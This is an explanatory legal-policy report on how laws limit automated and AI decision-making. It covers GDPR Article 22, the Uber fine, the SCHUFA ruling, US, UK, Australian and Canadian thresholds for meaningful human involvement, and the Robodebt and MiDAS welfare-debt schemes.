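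This partly settles whether OpenAI's red line includes detention. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles apply to its existing work with the Department of War, and the contract's restrictions are consistent with them. However, the published contract clause still depends on existing rules that require human approval, and the statement does not announce an amendment. OpenAI's leverage is also uncertain, because Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on.

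### Military decisions other than firing a weapon

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced on 2 June 2026, would put a broader limit into statute. It combines a general policy with a list of "high-consequence" applications, which includes nuclear targeting and launch, support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the Defense Department's systems, autonomous weapons, and the analysis of individuals in the United States. The secretary of defense could add others that carry a material risk of death, serious injury or a substantial violation of law. Each application would need written approval from an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior.

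Under the bill's general policy, AI may not "substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions involving force or detention, but the bill's list of high-consequence applications omits detention. The practical duties, such as testing, records and a named decision-maker with the power to override the system, apply only to applications on that list. Unless the secretary added detention, a program that recommends whom to detain would be subject to the policy but to none of these duties. Adding one line to the list would fix this drafting flaw. Existing rules reserve only part of the detention decision for people. Under US Army regulations, a tribunal of three officers determines a captive's status when it is in doubt, but soldiers make the initial capture without a tribunal.

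Being refused a security clearance can end a career, because many defence jobs require one. The 2024 framework covered clearances indirectly, through its category for classifying people as insider threats. Gillibrand's list does not mention them. Her bill would forbid the department to give people in the United States AI-generated risk scores without their informed consent, but applicants for a clearance ordinarily consent to checks, so the ban may not protect them. The older rules deal with clearances better, since a 1995 executive order describes eligibility for classified information as a discretionary decision based on the judgement of trained staff.

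The framework had a separate category for promotion and discharge. It covered AI that served as a "significant basis" for decisions about staff, a lower threshold than OMB's "principal basis", and it expressly included members of the armed forces. M-25-21 refers to "Federal employment", which does not obviously include soldiers, although its general effect test probably covers them. US law also reserves some of these decisions for people, but the protection varies with rank. A board of at least five officers considers officers for promotion, and an officer facing removal for misconduct can normally go before a board. Enlisted members with less than six years' service often have no right to a board before discharge.

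Medical triage, the ranking of patients by urgency, is harder to recognise as an adverse decision because no patient is formally refused care. But when surgeons are scarce, moving one casualty up the list moves another down. OMB's presumed categories include patient risk assessment and treatment, and Annex III lists emergency triage systems. Gillibrand's bill would cover military triage only if the secretary designated it as carrying a risk of death.

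Tests that depend on an affected individual are hard to apply to cyber operations. An attack on a foreign power grid may harm thousands of people, none of whom the attacker has identified, so Article 22 and OpenAI's principle about identifiable persons do not clearly cover it. OMB's test includes critical infrastructure and would fit better, but national security systems are exempt. The 2024 framework covered only a narrow class of cyber tools, mainly malicious software that could rewrite itself or spread without human oversight. Gillibrand's wording, based on effects outside the department's own systems, is clearer and covers more.

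Gillibrand had no cosponsors when she introduced the bill. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* reported that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft omits her ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

### What "social credit" means in law

OpenAI's example of a high-stakes automated decision is "social credit". The nearest legal equivalent is social scoring, which the AI Act has banned since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Companies must obey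 the ban as well as governments.

Texas has had a similar ban since 1 January 2026, but only for state and local government bodies. It applies only when the intent is to assign a social score or something like it, and it adds the infringement of a constitutional or other legal right to the prohibited outcomes.

If a housing office lowered a family's place on the waiting list because AI had scored their unpaid library fines, the office would probably break both laws. The Australian demerit points are less clear-cut. They record conduct over time and lead to a penalty, but the missed appointments and the lost payment belong to the same scheme, so a job seeker could not object that the penalty falls in an unrelated context. The job seeker would have to argue that losing the payment is disproportionate and that the software counts as AI.

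The wording of OpenAI's usage policy is stricter. It bans evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including social scoring, even if nothing bad happens to them as a result. Taken literally, the ban would stop a teacher from using ChatGPT to grade pupils' conduct.

These laws do little to settle what the example in OpenAI's announcement legally covers. A threat score computed from a prayer app's location data and used to detain someone fits the European definition well, because the data come from an unrelated context. But the AI Act excludes military use, and the Texas law does not bind the federal government. If OpenAI wants its red line to cover such a score, it has to write that into the contract.

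### Six decisions under the three methods

The table below applies OMB's effect test, the list of uses in Annex III and the rules that reserve decisions for people. It leaves aside the military exclusions and assumes that the software counts as AI and that its output is the principal basis for the decision. The last column uses Australian rules for the aged-care row and American rules for the other rows.

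The officer's promotion is the only decision that all the methods cover. The effect test covers all six decisions, but agencies have to apply it honestly. Annex III is easier to apply but omits the detention and the cyberattack, two of the gravest cases. Reservation protects officers and clearance applicants, who already have established procedures, but does little for the older person or the casualty. For most drafters, the best starting point is OMB's combination of a broad effect test and a list of cases presumed to be covered unless the agency rebuts the presumption in writing. A military version would need to add detention, clearances and discharge to that list.

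| Decision | Effect test (M-25-21) | List (Annex III) | Reserved for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an older person's home-care funding | Covered: access to government services | Covered: public benefits and services | Not covered: the rules prescribe the algorithm |
| Detaining a suspected fighter abroad | Covered: civil liberties | Not covered: no entry for military detention | Partly covered: a tribunal decides doubtful status, but not the initial capture |
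| Refusing a security clearance | Covered: access to employment | Doubtful: the employment entry does not mention clearances | Covered: trained staff must exercise judgement |
| Promoting an officer | Covered: employment | Covered: promotion | Covered: a board of officers considers candidates |
| Ranking casualties for surgery | Covered: health and safety | Covered: emergency triage | Not covered unless a medical rule requires a clinician to decide |
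| Disabling a foreign power grid | Covered: critical infrastructure | Not covered: the entry concerns running infrastructure safely | Unclear: much of the approval policy is classified |

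## Deciding when a decision counts as automated

Once drafters have chosen which decisions a limit covers, they must settle how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated. Suppose a rule forbids automated refusals of benefits, and an agency hires a clerk to click "approve" on every refusal its software produces. If the click exempts those refusals, the agency has complied by paying one salary, the applicants are no better off, and any other agency could avoid the rule the same way. At the other extreme, a rule that applies whenever software plays some part would cover a decision by an official who used a spreadsheet to work out an applicant's age.

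Legislators have set the threshold at several points between these extremes. Some laws base it on what the person did, and others on how much the software's output influenced the result. An agency can get around the first kind of test by adding a reviewer, at least until someone examines the reviewer's work. Adding a reviewer makes little difference under the second kind as long as the output still shapes the result.

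### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision only if it is "based solely on automated processing", however serious its effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treats the article as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

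Read literally, "solely" sets the narrowest threshold of all, because a clerk's glance at the screen would be enough to make the processing no longer the only basis for the decision. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they adopted in 2017. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the guidelines as requiring meaningful human involvement, so Article 22 still applies if the reviewer simply approves whatever the software produces. The guidelines also call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements are the regulators' interpretation, though, and the article itself still contains only the word "solely".

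In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation could then decide by automated means alone even if a person could make the decision. This would mainly loosen the contract exception, because a customer can currently argue that automation was not "necessary" if an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would keep the word "solely". PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) described the text as still unsettled in August 2026.

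### The Uber fine

That month the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about the automation. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed them permanently if the low ratings continued. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities.

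CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations, so the finding did not depend on how well anyone reviewed the cases. CNIL, the French authority, worked on the investigation. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

Uber disputes this and has appealed. A spokesperson told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company's policies include human reviews. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* gives Uber's figure of 126 drivers in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021, which covers only one year and leaves out suspected fraud. A small number of drivers might justify a smaller fine, but it doesn't change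 whether software made the decisions. The timing of any reviews matters more. If an employee looked at a case only after the driver objected, the software had already decided, and the employee was correcting an automated decision.

In an earlier case that drivers brought themselves, Uber argued that it had a human in the loop. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in April 2023. It found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). A company can therefore breach Article 22 with no reviewers, or with reviewers whose work makes no difference.

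### SCHUFA and the score that settles the result

The Court of Justice considered a harder case, in which one company calculated a score and another made the formal decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the estimates to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

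OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no action, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court answered yes in December 2023, after working through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and its preamble says a decision "may include a measure". The Court held that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
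- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, with no person involved in the calculation.
- **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score to OQ, because it would have made no decision. The lender might have to explain the score but could not, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Splitting the work between two companies would have left OQ without Article 22's protection.

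The judgment greatly lowers the threshold for counting a decision as automated. The Court did not examine what the bank's staff did with the application, so an employee's signature on the refusal would not have changed the ruling. The same reasoning would cover Australia's aged-care tool, if Australia had such a rule, because the class its algorithm assigns always determines the funding.

It is less certain how far the judgment extends. An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact, that a poor score led to refusal in "almost all cases". The Court gave no percentage. It is therefore unclear whether a lender that departs from the score in three cases out of ten draws on it strongly, and a national court would need the lender's figures to find out.

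Staff may agree with the software at a high rate because they accept whatever it recommends, or because they examine each application properly and find that the software was right. The second explanation is more plausible if the system is accurate. To tell which is true, a court needs evidence of what staff looked at before they agreed, as well as the agreement rate.

### The UK's "no meaningful human involvement"

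The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The statutory test is roughly the same as the one in the EU regulators' earlier guidelines.

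The consequences of automating a decision changed more than the threshold for counting it as automated. As Rijo explains, UK organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data such as health or ethnicity are involved. Under Article 22C, they must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Because an organisation that admits to automating a decision usually does not have to stop, it has less reason than it would under a ban to have a clerk approve decisions as a formality. Many people will therefore deal with a human only if they ask to.

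Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out the 20-second check, which would make the law easier to enforce. But the same power could be used to declare that a brief check is enough, and agencies could then lawfully avoid the threshold.

### Tests of influence in Australia, Colorado and Canada

Australia's new rule applies from 10 December 2026 to organisations and agencies under its Privacy Act. It covers a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, relays the government's explanation of these words. "Substantially" means that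 the program's contribution is a key factor in the person's decision, and "directly" means that it has a direct connection with making the decision. The rule can therefore cover a program even if a person makes the final decision.

The paper applies the wording to a hypothetical agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise aged care applications and recommend who is eligible, but always make the final decision themselves. The regulator left open for consultation whether the wording covers this use, but the recommendation looks like a key factor, since the staff base their decision on it. The regulator's September announcement of its finished guidance, OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), referred to programs that "make or inform" decisions, which is, if anything, broader than the statute.

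The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a public benefit. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or limiting the options. From January 2027, companies that use such systems must notify people beforehand. After an adverse outcome, they must describe the system's role within 30 days and offer human review on request, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This review is a duty for companies the law already covers, so providing it does not exempt them.

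Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sets the lowest threshold of these. It applies to federal departments and defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. A department must assess each system's impact and assign it one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The definition covers nearly all decision-support systems, and the impact level determines how much the department must do about each one.

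### Does a wide test cover every spreadsheet?

One objection to wide tests is that they cover software nobody worries about. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns Australian clients that the new rule may apply to ordinary software even where a person makes the final decision. The regulator agrees that "computer program" includes word processors and common apps. An agency that followed this reading could spend months listing harmless tools, and a list that included everything would tell the public very little.

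Legislators have responded by limiting their rules to software that does certain things. According to the Australian regulator, the rule there covers a Microsoft Excel formula that scores calls to a domestic violence hotline to help staff decide whom to answer first, but not one that calculates a caller's age from a date of birth. The age formula is excluded because it is not a key factor in the decision. Colorado also excludes some tools by type, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

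Excluding ordinary software altogether would be a mistake, since ordinary software cancelled the Australian job seekers' payments. A drafter worried about paperwork can limit the rule to serious decisions and reduce the duties for minor uses, without exempting simple programs that make important decisions.

Some exclusions may also be too broad. Colorado exempts a tool used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If a language model summarises a 60-page medical file and omits the one letter that supports the claim, the official will probably refuse the claim, even though the model recommended nothing. The exemption for summaries in the definition of a consequential decision applies only if the system produces no inference that materially influences the outcome. A claimant could argue that choosing what to leave out is such an inference. It would be safer to treat a summary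 as influential whenever the official reads it instead of the file.

The laws with wider tests impose weaker duties. Australia's new rule only requires an organisation to describe its programs in its privacy policy. Kate Chaney MP, the sponsor of the Australian bill, argues in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) for going further, with mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk government decisions. Article 22, which has a narrow threshold, imposes an outright prohibition. Legislators are reluctant to forbid everything that a wide test covers, so a drafter who wants both a wide test and strong duties will probably need to grade the duties, as Canada does.

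### What the official knew about the system

A much older test in English public law, known as the Tameside duty, can apply to officials who take advice from software. A decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock explained this duty in 1976, when the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools.

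The argument for applying the Tameside duty to software is that when an official relies on a program's recommendation, the program's reliability is relevant information. The official should therefore know, at least roughly, what data the program uses, how often it is wrong and which cases it handles badly. An official who knows none of this has not taken reasonable steps, and a court could quash the decision. The duty applies to decisions that people make, so it could cover an official whose involvement was real enough that the decision did not count as automated under Article 22, but who had no idea how far to trust the recommendation.

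A claimant would still have a difficult case. Courts largely let public bodies decide how much inquiry is enough, and intervene only when no reasonable body could have thought its inquiry sufficient. A department could reply that its specialists had tested the program and that the individual official was entitled to rely on them. The claimant would also have to find out what the official knew, which usually means obtaining internal documents.

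The Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in Ed Bridges's facial recognition case against South Wales Police gives the argument some support. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sexual bias, partly because the manufacturer kept details of the training data secret. The court held that this failure breached the force's duty to consider equality. That duty differs from the one in Tameside, but the court similarly expected a public body to investigate the software it relied on and did not accept commercial secrecy as an excuse.

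### A checklist for meaningful human involvement

These sources supply most of a definition of meaningful human involvement. Colorado's is the most detailed. Its reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must have training, must consider the available primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 similarly requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. Colorado's definition does not mention time, although a reviewer who has no time cannot do any of the other things. With time added, an inspector can ask five questions:

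- **Authority:** can the reviewer reach a different result without anyone else's permission, and without a penalty for doing so?
- **Competence:** does the reviewer understand both the rules for the decision and the system's known weaknesses?
- **Information:** does the reviewer see the underlying evidence, or only the output and a summary?
- **Time:** is the review time long enough to read that evidence and think about it?
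- **Recorded departures:** do records show when reviewers overrode the system, and why?

The first four describe conditions that must all be present, because a reviewer who lacks either information or authority is ineffective. Authority can also be partial. Chaney complains that the government's planned fix for aged care will apply only to cases that are "clearly incorrect", which would leave an assessor unable to correct a doubtful result. The fifth, recorded departures, provides evidence about the other four, which an inspector has to interpret.

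A hypothetical benefits officer approves 200 recommendations a day. For each case, her screen shows the recommendation, a short summary and an "approve" button. She may refuse a recommendation if she writes a justification. She knows benefits law well but has never seen the program's error rates. Last month she handled 4,000 cases and went against the recommendation in two.

She has authority on paper, but only disagreeing takes extra work. Her competence is incomplete because she cannot tell which kinds of case deserve suspicion. She lacks the information to find a mistake in the summary because she does not see the documents behind it. A working day of seven and a half hours gives her 2 minutes and 15 seconds per case, even with no breaks or other duties. That may be enough time to confirm that a form is complete, but not to read a medical report and compare it with the claim.

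An inspector needs an independent estimate of the program's error rate before drawing a conclusion from her two departures. If the program was wrong in 2 percent of cases, it made 80 mistakes that month, and her catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that she corrected) was at most 2.5 percent. If it was wrong only twice, she may have corrected both mistakes. The failures on information and time are enough to make her approval nominal, whatever the error rate.

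A colleague handles 20 cases a day, reads the full file and knows the program's weaknesses. She has more than 22 minutes per case, and last month she did not follow 30 of 400 recommendations. The table applies the tests to both officers, assuming that each law covers their agency and that the recommendation is a key factor in their decisions.

| Test | Officer with 200 cases a day | Colleague with 20 cases a day |
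|---|---|---|
| EU: "solely" automated, as regulators interpret it | Automated: her review is nominal | Not automated |
| EU: the decider "draws strongly" on the output (SCHUFA) | Automated: results almost always match the output | Unclear: 92.5 percent of results match |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Automated | Not automated |
| Australia: "substantially and directly related" | Rule applies | Rule applies |
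| Colorado: "materially influence" | Rule applies | Rule applies |
| Canada: "assists or replaces" judgement | Rule applies | Rule applies |

Because the colleague works carefully, the UK rule doesn't cover her decisions, but the Australian, Colorado and Canadian rules still do. Covering them is sensible if the agency's duty is to disclose or test the program, because its mistakes can still influence her. It would make little sense if the agency had to stop using the program, since she is already doing what a limit on automated decisions is meant to achieve. A drafter can use a test of influence to decide which systems an agency must disclose, test and keep records on, and the checklist to decide whether a person has really made the decision.

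## Choosing between a ban, approval beforehand and correction afterwards

A drafter who has settled which decisions a limit covers, and when they count as automated, still has to say what an agency must do about them. Rules for public administration take four main forms:

- a ban, under which a person makes the decision and software may at most supply information
- approval beforehand, under which software proposes a decision and nothing happens until a person approves it
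- approval of adverse decisions only, under which software may grant a request by itself but a person must approve a refusal or a cut, as in Medicare's WISeR programme in the United States
- automation with a right of appeal, under which software decides every case and a person looks at one only if somebody objects

### Five questions to ask about a decision

The choice depends first on whether the agency can undo the harm, which is often harder than cancelling the decision. An agency can refund a wrongly collected debt in a day, but the refund does not bring back the flat a family lost because it couldn't pay the rent. When none of the harm can be undone, a right of appeal is useless, which is one reason for banning AI from launching nuclear weapons.

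The second question is how much discretion the law leaves. A discretionary power calls for weighing the circumstances, but a program that applies a fixed rule skips that step, as the Australian job-seeker software did. The number of cases also matters, because approval beforehand takes staff time for every case, while appeals take staff time only when someone objects.

A drafter should also ask who would be harmed by delay. An applicant whose benefit claim waits three weeks for an official goes three weeks without money, while the treasury loses almost nothing if a demand for repayment of a five-year-old debt waits as long. Finally, the people affected must be able to contest the result, which means they have to hear of it, understand it, find the evidence against it and get by until someone rules on their objection.

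Requiring an official to approve adverse decisions, but not favorable ones, before they take effect often works well. Applicants who qualify are paid at once, and officials spend their time on the cases where a mistake hurts someone. But drafters have to define "adverse" carefully. If an applicant asks for 20 hours of home care and receives eight, the application has technically been approved, so under a rule that covers only refusals, no official would have to review the 12-hour cut. Automatic approvals also attract fraud, so the agency still needs to check a sample of them.

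Some groups want to ban automation in the gravest cases. People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026) proposes keeping automation out of complex cases, decisions to remove support or income essential to someone's health and wellbeing, and cases where the person cannot understand an explanation of the system. An agency can apply the criterion about essential income fairly easily because it knows what it is about to take away. The criterion about complex cases would be harder to apply because those cases must first be identified, and in an automated process the software usually does this.

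### The German and Swedish rules

In Germany, whether an administrative decision may be fully automated depends mainly on whether it involves discretion. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017 and reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion here means freedom to choose the outcome, and a margin of judgement means latitude in deciding whether a vague condition, such as a candidate's suitability, is met.

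Section 35a authorises nothing by itself, because the legislature has to pass a further provision for each type of decision. One such provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets public broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically, again only where there is no discretion. Germany has looser rules for taxes and social benefits, where an agency may automate a decision unless something about the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. In all these fields, the agency must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic process would miss.

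Some German legal scholars argue that full automation should be lawful even where the law leaves discretion, unless special circumstances might matter. Many discretionary decisions are routine, but the software would have to detect any special circumstances, which people often don't mention unless asked.

Sweden's rule is far more permissive. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lists automation as a way for an authority to make decisions, alongside decisions by one official or by several together. It makes no exception for discretionary decisions and requires no further statute. Magnusson Sjöberg, in *The Swedish Administrative Procedure Act and Digitalisation*, notes that agencies now have explicit support for automation but several questions about the rule of law remain open. For example, section 31 requires a record of who made each written decision,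 but nobody makes a fully automated one. Only the act's explanatory notes address this, by letting the agency record whatever applies.

Swedish agencies use this freedom heavily. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies that made 148 million decisions in 2019, of which 121 million, or 82 percent, were fully automated. None of them used AI; the programs applied fixed rules, and some Swedish agencies had worked this way since the 1970s.

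### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, also applied a fixed rule. Australian income support depends on what a recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office for the year or a period within it. The scheme compared the two records, and where they differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, or the department did not accept the explanation, software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

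Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the rest. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and reports her income correctly. She earns 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 that year. If her employer listed the whole year as her period of employment, the software spreads this sum over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

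The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under simplified rules, the benefit might be A$600 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would then reduce her entitlement by A$400, to A$200. She received A$600, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. The scheme also added a 10 percent penalty, so it would demand A$5,720 from her although she owes nothing.

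Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission on Robodebt. According to ANU Reporter, he found that almost no recipient who worked had completely stable earnings. Whiteford wrote in The Conversation that students fared especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who works full time until February and then starts a course has roughly the same income pattern as the woman in the example.

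### How the department removed the human checks

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department each year picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply exact pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these steps.

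The department planned 866,857 reviews for Robodebt's first three financial years alone, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. To manage this, it proposed to have recipients do the investigating, and they now had to disprove the debt. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told officers to direct people to the website. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months.

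Staff who did handle cases had little freedom to correct them. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint that officers were not allowed to compare the automated result with evidence that the person or the employer had already provided. To collect debts, the department could order a bank or the tax office to hand over a debtor's money, and software generated the vast majority of these orders.

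The problem was already visible in a 2015 pilot, in which only about 40 percent of recipients contacted the department. The Royal Commission inferred that 60 percent of the planned reviews would end in probably inaccurate debts. The department still expanded the system from a limited release to about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

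Requiring an official's approval would not by itself have prevented this. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the programme, in which staff still relied on the employer's figure if the recipient did not respond. An officer who has to accept an average as proof reaches the same wrong result as the software, but more slowly. The older method was safer because officers had to find out what the person actually earned.

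### Why appeals did not stop Robodebt

Recipients could ask the department to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but many never reached that point. The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer opened, so some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum, and some employers had gone out of business. People also paid money they did not owe because they felt unable to disprove the debt.

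Some recipients did appeal, and tribunal members repeatedly ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department disagreed but did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level. It corrected the individual debts as directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn that people in their position had won.

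The department also avoided a court ruling on income averaging at first. When Madeleine Masterton brought a Federal Court case in 2019, it recalculated her debt as zero. A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended when the government agreed that averaged income could not establish a debt. The minister stopped the practice in November 2019, more than four years after it began.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on compensation, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Each successful appeal had corrected one debt but had not changed the method that produced it.

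### What the Royal Commission found, and the compensation

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The policy department's own lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials advised that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the departments withheld information and misled the Ombudsman's office. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

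The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which concern automation in general. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts can examine. The second is that it consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions. Other recommendations address the tribunal, including one to publish first-level rulings with significant legal conclusions.

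The government agreed in 2020 to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. A first class-action settlement added about A$112 million. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission published documents they had never seen. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered. Those who paid money towards an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750, and people with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment.

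Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. Some people will have waited more than a decade for full correction. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of a relative, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. A drafter who considered only whether a decision could be formally reversed would have classed Robodebt as low-risk, because a debt is formally among the easiest decisions to reverse.

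### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's experience weakens the case for blaming Robodebt on dishonest officials rather than on its form. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which searched benefit records for fraud. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly, dividing a quarter's pay across the weeks of that quarter. When the result conflicted with what a claimant had reported, the software sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. Claimants who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. The state then took money from their wages and tax refunds.

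The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years. It found that 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played a part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed, but an error rate of 44 percent is far too high for accusations of fraud. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and many learned of the finding only after the deadline, when the state took their money. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

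### When appeals are enough

In both schemes, not responding counted against people, they had to produce the evidence, and collection went ahead without waiting for their answer. A defender of automation could reasonably reply that all three are design faults that an agency can fix by confirming that people received the notice, explaining the calculation and suspending collection during a dispute. These changes would have spared many people, but they would not have addressed the number of errors.

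If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wronged people who appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed, then the share of decisions still wrong after appeals is e × (1 − a × s). If one wronged person in ten appeals and all of them win, appeals remove a tenth of the errors. A system that is wrong in 1 percent of cases ends up at 0.9 percent, which may be tolerable for small sums. MiDAS was wrong in 85 percent of cases when it acted alone, and the same rate of successful appeals would still leave 76.5 percent wrong. Appeals are therefore enough only if the system is already accurate, or if the agency uses each successful appeal to find and correct similar cases, which Robodebt's department could have done with the rulings it had but ignored.

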